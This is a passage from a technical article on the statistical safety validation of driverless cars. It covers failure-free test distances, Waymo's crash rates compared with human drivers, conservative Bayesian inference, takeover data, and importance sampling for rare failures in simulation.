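where $\beta$ is the chance that the test misses a real improvement and the $z$ values come from the normal distribution (1.645 for 95% confidence, 0.842 for an 80% chance of success). For a fleet with 20% fewer deaths, the distance is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for their 100 cars.

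Fleets have since grown. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) estimates that Waymo's cars drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about a year and a half, and driving 11 billion would take around 65 years.

### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Developers usually repair a system after it fails, so its reliability grows. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why diminishing returns make it hard to reach very low failure rates this way. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so they take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units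 of running time after the 40th failure, and testing had already taken 22 times that long. After the 130th failure, the estimated mean time had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken about 70 times that long. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated one such trend, from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen to 0.00077 after testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued unbroken, the program would reach the flight controller's target after 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the final repair except a long run without failures, so the formula for $\tau$ applies again.

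Systems that rarely have to respond are an exception. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a program that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years.

Redundancy is another possible way to reduce the testing needed, but it depends on the channels failing independently. If two independent channels each fail in one hour out of 31,600, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and the makers can test each channel in about 95,000 hours. If 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, the joint failure rate is about 300 times as high. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at these levels, because the tester would have to observe joint failures,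 which are too rare to observe.

A target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour seems reasonable, since it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and Littlewood and Strigini do not conclude that it is meaningless. Their argument also does not imply that aircraft miss the target. In the talk *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, Strigini (2025) described scheduled air travel as remarkably safe, and recalled Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned its $10^{-9}$ requirement into a claimed fact.

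### Ways to shorten the test

For cars, the failure-free formula appears in ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken, for example because its software misreads a scene. The standard's example is an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason, so that another car may run into it from behind. These false brakings must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Engineers divide the yearly miles of all vehicles by the yearly number of rear-end collisions, take the inverse as the acceptable rate $A$, and compute $\tau$. The standard sets no confidence level, and its example uses 67%. Raising that to 99% makes the test about 4.2 times as long. (Betschinske and colleagues give a factor of 4.6, which would fit a starting level of 63%.)

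Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce this distance, and they describe their ratings as subjective. Continental, a car-parts supplier, funded the work.

**Splitting the harm.** Most false brakings hurt nobody, so a limit on harm allows a looser limit on the behaviour itself. If $A_H$ is the acceptable rate of harm, the acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour is

$$R_{HB}=\frac{A_H}{P(S\mid C)\,P(C\mid E)\,P(E\mid HB)}$$

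Here $P(E\mid HB)$ is exposure, the probability that the behaviour happens where it could do harm. $P(C\mid E)$ is the probability that nobody can then control the situation, and $P(S\mid C)$ is the probability that the outcome is severe enough to count.

A hypothetical limit of one injury per 10 million miles would need a 30-million-mile test. If another car is close behind in 20% of false brakings, its driver cannot stop in time in 10% of those cases, and half of the resulting collisions injure someone, then 1% of false brakings lead to an injury. The system can therefore brake falsely up to once per 100,000 miles and still meet the limit, so the test needs only 300,000 miles.

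The argument now depends on those three percentages, and the formula does not account for errors in them. If a car is actually close behind in 40% of cases, the new limit is twice as lenient as it should be. The percentages can also depend on the system. If crowded traffic confuses the sensors, false braking will happen mostly when a car is close behind.

**Splitting the behaviour.** Engineers can also look for a more frequent event that has to come first:

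$$\mathbb{E}[HB]=P(HB\mid\text{trigger})\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{trigger}]$$

A braking system brakes falsely only after it has wrongly predicted a collision, and most wrong predictions don't lead to braking. Suppose the makers are 97.5% confident that at most 2% of wrong predictions lead to braking. To show that false braking occurs less than once per 100,000 miles, they then need to show only that wrong predictions occur less than once per 2,000 miles. If they show this with 97.5% confidence too, the two risks of error add up to at most 5%, so they can be at least 95% confident in the combined claim.

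Whether this saves any driving depends on where the 2% comes from. The makers would need to observe 183 wrong predictions to support that figure, even if none led to braking. At one per 2,000 miles, that would take 366,000 miles, more than the 300,000-mile test they wanted to avoid. Betschinske and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. They propose running the new software on recordings from older cars. The makers must then show that those recordings produce the same kinds of wrong prediction as the new car's sensors would, and there is no established method for showing this.

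**Sequential testing.** Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, lets engineers check the result continuously instead of fixing the distance in advance. They choose an unacceptable rate $r_0$ and a better rate $r_1$ that they hope the system meets. As the miles accumulate, they compare how probable the observed failures are under each rate. After $k$ failures, the system passes once it has driven

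$$\tau\ge\frac{\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}+k\ln\frac{r_0}{r_1}}{r_0-r_1}$$

A similar formula determines when the system fails the test. For the braking system, let $r_0$ be one false braking per 100,000 miles and $r_1$ one per 400,000, with $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.2$. With no false brakings, the system passes at about 370,000 miles, later than in the fixed test. Each false braking adds about 185,000 miles without forcing a restart, but a second one before about 162,000 miles ends the test in failure. A system that achieves $r_1$ passes about 80% of the time, compared with 47% in the fixed test.

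Betschinske and colleagues warn against a published version of this method that compares the acceptable failure rate with a worse one. That test can be short, but it no longer limits the chance that an unacceptable system passes.

**Extreme value analysis.** Near misses are far more common than collisions, and their pattern may reveal how often a collision will happen. Engineers choose a measure of how close each encounter came to disaster, such as the braking needed to avoid a crash. They then fit a curve to the most extreme values and extend it to the point of collision. A common form is

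$$R_{\text{collision}}=r_u\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $r_u$ is the rate of encounters beyond some threshold, $y$ is the gap between that threshold and a collision, and $\sigma$ and $\xi$ set the scale and shape of the curve. As $\xi$ approaches 0, the bracketed term becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

Suppose a car drives 100,000 miles and has 200 encounters that require braking harder than 4 m/s², exceeding that threshold by 0.5 m/s² on average. Suppose also that it will crash if an encounter requires more than 8 m/s². With $\xi=0$, the curve predicts one collision per 1.5 million miles. With $\xi=0.1$ and the same average excess, it predicts one per 290,000 miles, about five times as many collisions. The 200 encounters are too few to tell the two curves apart reliably.

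Åsljung and colleagues, whose studies Betschinske and colleagues review, applied the method to records of human driving. Their estimated collision rates were consistent with traffic statistics, and they needed much less driving than a failure-free test would. The accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on how they measured closeness.

The other six approaches are less developed or give up more:

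| Approach | How it would save distance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Test each channel against a looser limit | Channels may fail together, and checking this takes full knowledge of the design |
| Lower confidence | Accept a larger chance of passing a bad system | Hard to justify as anything but a weaker test |
| Bayesian statistics | Count evidence from before the test | No standard way to turn that evidence into a prior |
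| High-yield routes | Drive where failures are likely, then reweight | Nobody has published a working method for whole routes |
| Virtual field test | Convert old recordings to what new sensors would have seen | No published check that the conversion is accurate |
| Scenario-based testing | Test selected situations and weight them by frequency | No agreed threshold for having covered enough situations |

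Betschinske and colleagues conclude that all ten methods have substantial shortcomings and that none can fully replace field testing. They most want further research on splitting the behaviour and on extreme value analysis, because both also help engineers understand how a system comes close to failing. Members of the team have published their own versions of both.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

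Waymo used commercial service to accumulate the miles that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical to drive before release. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. The crash rate includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

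The benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic volumes for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two human drivers involves two benchmark vehicles, while a collision with a Waymo usually involves only one Waymo. They also raise the human benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported.

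Waymo uses an exact Poisson method for its 95% intervals and plots them as error bars. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and differences. The intervals below come from applying the same method to those counts, assuming the benchmark has no uncertainty.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
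| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

With 183 crashes, chance is no longer the main source of uncertainty for injuries. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction 74%, which lies outside the interval. Waymo concedes that it has no straightforward way to put an interval on that correction. It also lacks the data to adjust for time of day, and it pools all its software releases, so the constant-rate assumption describes an average over several versions of the car. None of this comes near to explaining away the result, since the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high. Crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and there Waymo made no correction for unreported human crashes. An outside analysis, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, applied its own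 test for which crashes the police would normally record, and counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body.)

The reduction varies widely by city and type of crash. It is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected, but its 88 rear-end injury crashes were only 48% fewer than the 169 expected. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the Waymo is usually the car in front. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them.

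The data are much less conclusive about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would have been just short of the 275 million miles required in the RAND calculation. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, apparently none of them Waymo's fault. A collision of several vehicles in San Francisco killed one person, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo, and a pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026. The article does not present these as a complete list. The Dallas crash falls outside Waymo's comparison, which stops in June and does not include that city.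 The other two could be among the three crashes with serious injury or death that Waymo's rates imply, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

If those two deaths are the full count, the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles. At the low end, Waymo's rate would be a twelfth of the human rate of 1.09, and at the high end almost two and a half times as high. (The comparison is rough, because the human rate is national and includes freeways.)

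More driving could narrow this uncertainty fairly soon if the cars are as safe as the injury figures suggest. Suppose their true death rate is 80% below the human one. A test planned in advance that allowed at most two deaths in 578 million miles would then have an 87% chance of showing that their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. That distance is a little over twice what Waymo had covered by June 2026.

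## Combining test results with earlier evidence

Road tests are rarely the only evidence about a driverless car. By the time the tests begin, its makers have simulated the car, checked its safety monitors and perhaps operated an earlier version for years. The failure-free test does not use this evidence. Bayesian inference can include it as a prior belief, which the test results then update. This can make the required test distance much shorter, but the conclusion then depends on how accurate the prior is.

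### Updating a belief about a failure rate

Let $X$ be the car's unknown probability of a death per mile, and let $F$ be the assessor's prior distribution for it. Suppose the car has driven $n$ miles with $k$ deaths. The *likelihood* measures how well a rate of $x$ explains that result:

$$L(x)=x^k(1-x)^{n-k}$$

Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that $X$ is no higher than some limit $p$:

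$$P(X\le p\mid \text{test result})=\frac{\int_0^p L(x)\,dF(x)}{\int_0^1 L(x)\,dF(x)}$$

The numerator adds up the likelihood over the acceptable rates, weighted by the prior, and the denominator adds it up over all rates.

If many deaths occur during testing, the likelihood has a sharp peak near the observed rate, and most reasonable priors lead to similar answers. There is no such peak if no deaths occur. A million miles without a death is almost equally probable at a rate of one death per billion miles and at one per trillion, so which rate is more plausible depends almost entirely on the prior.

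Two standard priors for an assessor with no information show the difference. The flat prior treats all rates as equally plausible, while Jeffreys' prior gives extra weight to rates near zero. The table shows the miles each requires for 95% confidence. The limit $p$ differs from row to row, so the mileages are comparable only within a row.

| Deaths seen | Flat prior | Jeffreys' prior | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
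| 0 | 275 million | 176 million | 36% |
| 1 | 1.15 billion | 0.95 billion | 18% |
| 43 | 6.40 billion | 6.33 billion | 1% |

When no deaths have occurred, the choice between two priors meant to express ignorance makes as much difference as about 100 million miles of driving. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until the industry agrees on a method for turning earlier knowledge into a prior.

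### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior assigns a probability to every range of rates, and no assessor has evidence for that much detail. Researchers at City, University of London, including Strigini, developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

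In their 2020 study of road testing, Zhao and colleagues ask for two beliefs:

$$P(X\le\epsilon)=\theta,\qquad P(X\ge p_l)=1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the engineering goal, a rate well below the limit $p$, and $\theta$ is the assessor's confidence before road testing that the car meets this goal. The floor $p_l$ is the lowest rate any car could achieve, which is above zero because a tyre can burst however good the software is.

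Their Theorem 1 gives the lowest confidence in the limit $p$ that is consistent with these beliefs. In terms of the likelihood $L(x)$, it is

$$\frac{\theta L(x_1)}{\theta L(x_1)+(1-\theta)L(x_3)}\qquad\text{for } p>\epsilon$$

where $x_1$ lies between $p_l$ and $\epsilon$, and $x_3$ is at or above $p$. This corresponds to a prior that allows only two possible rates, $x_1$ with probability $\theta$ and $x_3$ with probability $1-\theta$.

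The worst prior has only two points, each a possible failure rate. The possible rates fall into three groups: those that meet the goal, those between the goal and the limit, and those above the limit. Within each group, the average likelihood equals the likelihood at some single rate, so for any prior the assessor might hold, there is a prior with one point per group that gives the same answer. The assessor's beliefs do not require any probability in the middle group, and moving probability from there to above the limit lowers confidence, so the worst prior leaves that group empty. It places one point where the test result is least likely among the rates that meet the goal, and the other where the result is most likely among the rates above the limit.

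If the test produced no deaths, the likelihood falls steadily as the rate rises. The good point is therefore at $\epsilon$ and the bad point just above $p$. In other words, the car either barely meets its goal or barely misses the limit, and those two cases are the hardest for a test to tell apart. For a required confidence $c$ and very small rates, the distance is

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

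Zhao and colleagues set $p$ at the human rate of $1.09\times10^{-8}$ and $\epsilon$ at a hundredth of that, $1.09\times10^{-10}$. For 95% confidence and $\theta=0.9$, the logarithm is $\ln(19/9)=0.747$. Dividing this by $p-\epsilon=1.079\times10^{-8}$ gives 69 million miles.

| Prior confidence $\theta$ | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million |
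| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.94 | 18 million |
| 0.95 | 0 |

The classical test takes 275 million miles, nearly the same distance needed by an assessor who gives the car an even chance of meeting its goal. The comparison is rough because 95% confidence means something different in each case.

With $\theta=0.9$, the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough. Driving 69 million miles only about doubles the odds, to 19 to 1, so most of the final confidence was there before the test. The goal $\epsilon$ matters much less than $\theta$. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car is ten times as safe as human drivers, rather than a hundred times, the required distance rises from 69 to 76 million miles. However, no amount of driving can support a claim stricter than $\epsilon$, because the stated beliefs don't specify how probable such low rates are.

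### After a death

A single death adds a factor of $x$ to the likelihood, so the result is very unlikely for a car that almost never kills anyone. In the worst prior, the good point therefore moves from $\epsilon$ down to the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at $10^{-15}$.

If a death occurs just as the car completes its 69 million miles, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to about 0.0002%. Restoring it to 95% takes roughly 1.5 billion more miles without another death. The classical test that allows one death requires 435 million miles in total.

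Zhao and colleagues published results for two stricter limits. With $\theta=0.9$, showing a rate below $4.12\times10^{-9}$ after one death takes 3.88 billion miles, and showing a rate below $8.72\times10^{-9}$ after 43 deaths takes 78.9 billion. With the flat prior, the distances are 1.15 billion and 6.40 billion miles. They also print classical distances of 243 million and 4.97 billion miles, but these come from a formula for showing only that the cars beat the human rate, which is a weaker claim. A rate of 43 deaths in 78.9 billion miles is a sixteenth of the second limit, so it is hard to see what danger the extra driving guards against.

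These results also depend heavily on the floor, which had no effect when there were no deaths. Raising it from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-12}$ cuts the 3.88 billion miles to 2.2 billion. With a floor of zero, one death would permanently reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the floor from accident statistics for mechanical failures, but these statistics would have to cover trillions of miles to distinguish between values this small.

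### A new software version or a new city

Discarding all the earlier miles after every software update or move to a new city is wasteful, but counting them in full assumes that the change did no harm. Theorem 2 of Zhao and colleagues covers the cases in between. Let $X$ be the death rate of the old version and $Y$ that of the new one. The assessor keeps the beliefs about $X$ and adds a confidence $\phi$ that the new version is no worse:

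$$P(Y\le X)=\phi$$

The new version must also respect the floor. The worst prior now has three points:

- Both versions barely meet the goal $\epsilon$, with probability $\phi+\theta-1$.
- Both barely miss the limit $p$, with probability $1-\theta$.
- The old version is almost perfect and the new one barely misses the limit, with probability $1-\phi$.

After $n_A$ death-free miles on the old version and $n_B$ on the new, the lowest confidence that the new version meets the limit is approximately

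$$\frac{(\phi+\theta-1)\,e^{-\epsilon(n_A+n_B)}}{(\phi+\theta-1)\,e^{-\epsilon(n_A+n_B)}+(1-\theta)\,e^{-p(n_A+n_B)}+(1-\phi)\,e^{-p_l n_A-p\,n_B}}$$

If $\phi+\theta$ is 1 or less, the guaranteed confidence is zero. With $\theta=0.9$ and the same goal and limit as before, the new version needs these distances:

| Death-free miles on the old version | Needed on the new version, $\phi=0.99$ | Needed on the new version, $\phi=0.8$ |
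|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 19 million | 177 million |
| 358 million | 0 | 161 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 258 million |

(Zhao and colleagues give "around 170 million" for the 177 million case.) An assessor who is certain that the change did no harm can count the old miles in full, and 69 million of them are enough. A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles of driving on the new version. With 20% doubt, the new version needs more than the 69 million miles that the old one needed. This is because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the goal, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, which is a weaker starting point.

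The last row is even stranger, because extra safe miles on the old version make the new one harder to approve. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) traces this to the third point of the prior. A very long safe record makes it more likely that the old version is almost perfect, and in the worst prior, the new version always fails to meet the limit when that is true. The longer record therefore also increases doubt about the new version.

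The paradox disappears if the assessor can defend a stronger belief, that the new version is no worse with probability $\phi$ *however safe the old one was*. This belief is reasonable for a car that gains an independent safety monitor and is otherwise unchanged, since the monitor is unlikely to cause accidents that the old car would have avoided. As the old version's mileage grows, the guaranteed confidence rises towards the value from Theorem 1 with $\phi$ in place of $\theta$. With $\phi=0.99$ and a very long record for the old version, the confidence is about 99% before the new version has driven any miles. The belief is much harder to defend for a retrained neural network, which may have lost some abilities while gaining others.

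Moving to new conditions raises a similar question, and there data can at least inform $\phi$. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through a winter and will now drive in summer. Hazardous scenarios make up 14% of winter driving in their example and 9% of summer driving, and they take this as grounds for setting $\phi$ at 0.9. They estimate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The step from the two percentages to 0.9 is still a judgement, since nothing in the comparison rules out 0.8 or 0.95. (Their confidence figures are also too high for the stated beliefs. After 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios they report at least 89.9%, but a prior that satisfies all their conditions gives 84.7%.)

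### The limits of the guarantee

The worst prior depends on the question. When an assessor asks how confident they can be that the death rate is below a limit, as in the discussion so far, the most damaging possibility is a rate just above the limit. Such a rate adds little to the expected death rate, so if the assessor asks for that average instead, the worst prior has its bad point at a much higher rate, close to one death in the total distance driven so far.

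Using the wrong one of these priors can be dangerous. With $\theta=0.9$ and one million death-free miles, the prior that is worst for confidence puts the expected death rate at about a ninth of the human rate, but the true worst case is 3.6 times the human rate. The prior that is worst for the expected rate gives 96% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver, but the correct minimum is 90%, hardly more than the assessor's initial confidence. The car would therefore pass after one million miles instead of 69 million.

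Zhao and colleagues warn that any such error is optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive another worst prior for the probability that a system will get through its next $m$ tasks without failing. They describe the method's conservatism as relative, not absolute.

The guarantee also assumes that the statistical model is right. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects that a single accident rate per mile ignores the mix of driving conditions. Popov proposes keeping separate beliefs about the accident rate in each condition and about how often each condition occurs, and updating them all.

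The talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) gives an invented example with five conditions. The assessor expects 10% of miles to be in the most dangerous condition. A fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in that condition. The estimated accident rate falls in every condition, but the overall estimate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per thousand miles because dangerous miles are more common than the assessor thought. In a model with a single accident rate, the same 500 miles would lower the estimate.

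In Popov's comparison, the conservative method was slightly more optimistic than the five-condition model when there were no accidents. With two accidents in 500 miles, it became so pessimistic that Popov calls it "brittle", which matches the collapse after a single death. Salako and Muhammad reply in their 2026 study of safety monitors that the method would have been conservative if it had included the driving conditions. They are right, but the assessor must then already know which details matter.

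### Trends in human takeovers

Deaths are too rare to reveal a trend. A possible alternative is to count takeovers, when safety drivers take control from the car, either after the car prompts them to or on their own initiative. Takeovers are far more frequent than serious accidents, and California makes companies report them.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's takeover records in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. These models forecast failure rates by extrapolating how failures become rarer as engineers improve a system. The forecasts were accurate enough to help plan further tests after the team corrected them using the models' past errors, but the team rejects them as evidence of safety.

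One reason is that the takeover rate measures the driver as well as the car. Nervous drivers intervene when nothing is wrong, and a danger that neither the car nor the driver notices leaves no record unless it ends in a crash. Drivers also pay less attention as the car improves. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors in some period and an alert driver catches 90 of them. An update halves the errors to 50, but the driver has come to trust the car and catches only 30. Takeovers have fallen by two thirds, while uncaught errors have doubled from 10 to 20. A company under pressure to report fewer takeovers could also tell its drivers to intervene less.

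The other reason, which applies to any trend, is that a falling failure rate over many updates does not show that the latest update was an improvement, and the latest version is the one that will carry passengers. If that update made the car much worse, the forecast would stay the same until new failures came in.

Zhao and colleagues think takeover data can legitimately be used only as a source for $\theta$. Analysts would first have to remove the needless interventions and find the dangers that went unnoticed. They would also have to show that the model's past predictions with 99% confidence were right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely checked.

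### Where θ comes from

Conservative Bayesian inference protects the assessor from unjustified detail in the prior, but the main objection to it is that the assessor can still choose an unjustified prior confidence, $\theta$. If the assessor claims 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.8, the 95% confidence calculated after 69 million death-free miles should be 89%. If the evidence supports only 0.5, it should be 68%.

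Zhao and colleagues propose several sources for $\theta$. The most promising is conventional verification of a simple safety subsystem, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop. The assessor would then ask what fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to have no dangerous faults. Failure-free simulated driving could raise $\theta$ further.

Salako and Muhammad add formal interviews, in which experts say how surprised they would be by various outcomes. Nuclear regulators have used such methods where data were scarce. The interviews make the judgement easier to examine, but Salako and Muhammad accept that the interviews may not lead to a single correct value, and advise repeating the calculation for each value if several are defensible.

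These sources provide weak evidence for a goal as strict as the main example's $1.09\times10^{-10}$. Confirming that one earlier system met that goal would take about 27 billion death-free miles. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of such systems meet it, an assessor would need to see 29 of them do so without exception. No such record exists, and Zhao and colleagues concede that their form of prior belief may not be defensible for this goal. Popov also doubts that safety monitors can justify a high $\theta$, and cites research that found them far from perfect.

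A less ambitious goal is easier to defend. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the car is twice as safe as human drivers, the test takes 137 million miles, which is still only half the classical distance. For machines on farms or closed industrial sites, the limit might be one failure per 1,000 miles and the goal one per 10,000. With $\theta=0.9$, the test takes about 830 failure-free miles instead of the classical 3,000. Confirming that an earlier machine met its goal takes about 30,000 miles, so a company could realistically build the record that $\theta$ requires.

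For cars on public roads, assessors can also predict safety over a shorter period than the car's lifetime. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes releasing a new system in stages, with safe operation at each stage supporting a larger next one, so that the assessor has to predict only the next stage. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, a car with $\theta=0.9$ and one million death-free miles has at least a 97% chance of completing another million without a death, and at least a 99.6% chance of completing another 100,000. With $\theta=0.5$, the lower bound for the next million falls to 83%.

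## Estimating the probability of rare failures in simulation

Testers can repeat simulated runs millions of times, so they can estimate failure probabilities too small for any road test to measure. They draw conditions from the operational model $p(x)$, run the system under each one and record the failure indicator $f(x)$. Very rare failures take too many runs to estimate this way, and the methods that need fewer runs depend on knowing roughly which conditions lead to failure. All these methods reduce only sampling error, so the estimate still includes any error from $p(x)$ or the simulator.

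### Plain Monte Carlo sampling

The plain Monte Carlo estimate of $P_{\text{fail}}$ is the fraction of $N$ runs that fail. Because $f(x)$ is either 0 or 1, its variance is $P_{\text{fail}}(1-P_{\text{fail}})$, and averaging over $N$ independent runs divides this by $N$. Dividing the standard deviation by $P_{\text{fail}}$ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{1}{P_{\text{fail}}}\sqrt{\frac{P_{\text{fail}}(1-P_{\text{fail}})}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-P_{\text{fail}}}{N\,P_{\text{fail}}}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,P_{\text{fail}}}}$$

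The expected number of failures is $N P_{\text{fail}}$, so estimating $P_{\text{fail}}$ with a 10% error takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. At a failure probability of $10^{-5}$, that means 10 million runs. If each run takes a second, one processor needs almost four months.

The 10% is one standard deviation, so about a third of such estimates are off by more than that. For a 95% chance of an estimate within 10% of the true probability, the tester needs about 38 million runs.

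Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, points out that the formula for the error of plain sampling does not contain the number of input variables. So plain sampling works as well with a thousand disturbances as with one, and engineers often use it to check other methods.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws conditions from a different distribution $q(x)$, the *proposal*, which produces failures more often. Each failure then counts with a weight that corrects for the changed odds:

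$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i),\qquad x_i\sim q$$

If the proposal $q$ makes a condition 1,000 times as likely as it is in operation, a failure under that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average for any $q$ that gives every failing condition some chance of appearing, but its variance depends on $q$.

The ideal proposal is the failure distribution, $p(x)f(x)/P_{\text{fail}}$. For the original runway camera, this means flying 80% of simulated approaches in fog with the lights off and 20% into a low sun. The weights, 0.008/0.8 and 0.002/0.2, both equal 0.01, so a single run gives the exact failure probability. Writing down this proposal requires already knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$, so in practice testers look for a proposal close to it.

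Suppose a system fails when a single disturbance exceeds 4, and the disturbance follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The failure probability is $3.17\times10^{-5}$, and plain sampling needs about 3.2 million runs for a 10% error. Now let the proposal be a normal distribution centred on 4, with the same spread. Half of all runs fail, and each failure has the weight

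$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=e^{8-4x}$$

which is 0.00034 at $x=4$ and smaller beyond. Writing $Z$ for a standard normal variable, the squared relative error of a single run is

$$\frac{e^{16}\,P(Z>8)}{P_{\text{fail}}^2}-1\approx 4.5$$

Dividing 4.5 by $0.1^2$ gives about 450 runs, a saving of a factor of 7,000.

### A failure region that the proposal misses

Suppose the same system also fails when the disturbance falls below −4. The true failure probability doubles to $6.33\times10^{-5}$. The tester doesn't know about the second region and uses the proposal centred on 4, which produces a value below −4 about once in $1.6\times10^{15}$ draws. After 450 runs, the tester has seen about 225 failures, all from disturbances above 4. The estimate is about $3.2\times10^{-5}$, half the true value, and the standard error calculated from the runs is still about 10% of the estimate.

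The formula is still correct on average, but only because of draws that will never happen in practice. A draw at −4 would have a weight of about 26 billion, and one such draw in 450 runs would raise the estimated probability to about 59 million. The true variance is so large that a reliable 10% error would take about $10^{17}$ runs, whereas plain sampling needs 1.6 million.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result for failures above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$, with $k$ between 0 and 3, and a proposal centred on $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, but the error the tester calculates from the runs very probably looks moderate.

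They address this by finding the most likely failure in each part of the failure region and centring one component of the proposal on each. In the example, half the draws would come from a normal distribution centred on 4 and half from one centred on −4, and about 450 runs would again be enough.

That requires knowing every part of the failure region. Arief and colleagues propose learning the region with a neural network that never labels a failing condition as safe, so that the estimate errs on the high side. This property holds if, roughly, increasing any disturbance never turns a failure into a success. The two-region example violates that assumption, because raising the disturbance from −5 to 0 makes the system safe.

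A small plain sample is a cruder safeguard. In 100,000 plain runs, there is a 96% chance of at least one failure below −4, which would alert the tester. The number of runs needed for this check is inversely proportional to the probability of the missed region.

### The cross-entropy method

Testers rarely know where to centre the proposal. The *cross-entropy method* moves it towards the failures in stages, using a graded measure $g(x)$ of how close each run came to failure. Corso and colleagues describe two common measures. The miss distance is the smallest gap between the vehicles during the run. Engineers compute the second measure, *robustness*, from a safety rule written in formal logic. It is positive when the run obeys the rule, with larger values for wider margins, and negative when the run breaks it.

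The method chooses the proposal from a fixed family, such as normal distributions:

1. **Start** with a proposal equal or close to $p(x)$.
2. **Run** the system on $N$ draws and rank the runs by closeness to failure.
3. **Set a threshold** that a chosen fraction of the runs pass, usually between 1% and 20%. If this is stricter than actual failure, use actual failure.
4. **Refit** the proposal to the runs that passed, giving each the weight $p(x)/q(x)$.
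5. **Repeat** until the threshold reaches actual failure, then estimate the probability from fresh runs with the final proposal.

If $\theta$ stands for the proposal's parameters (here not a failure probability or a prior confidence), step 4 chooses

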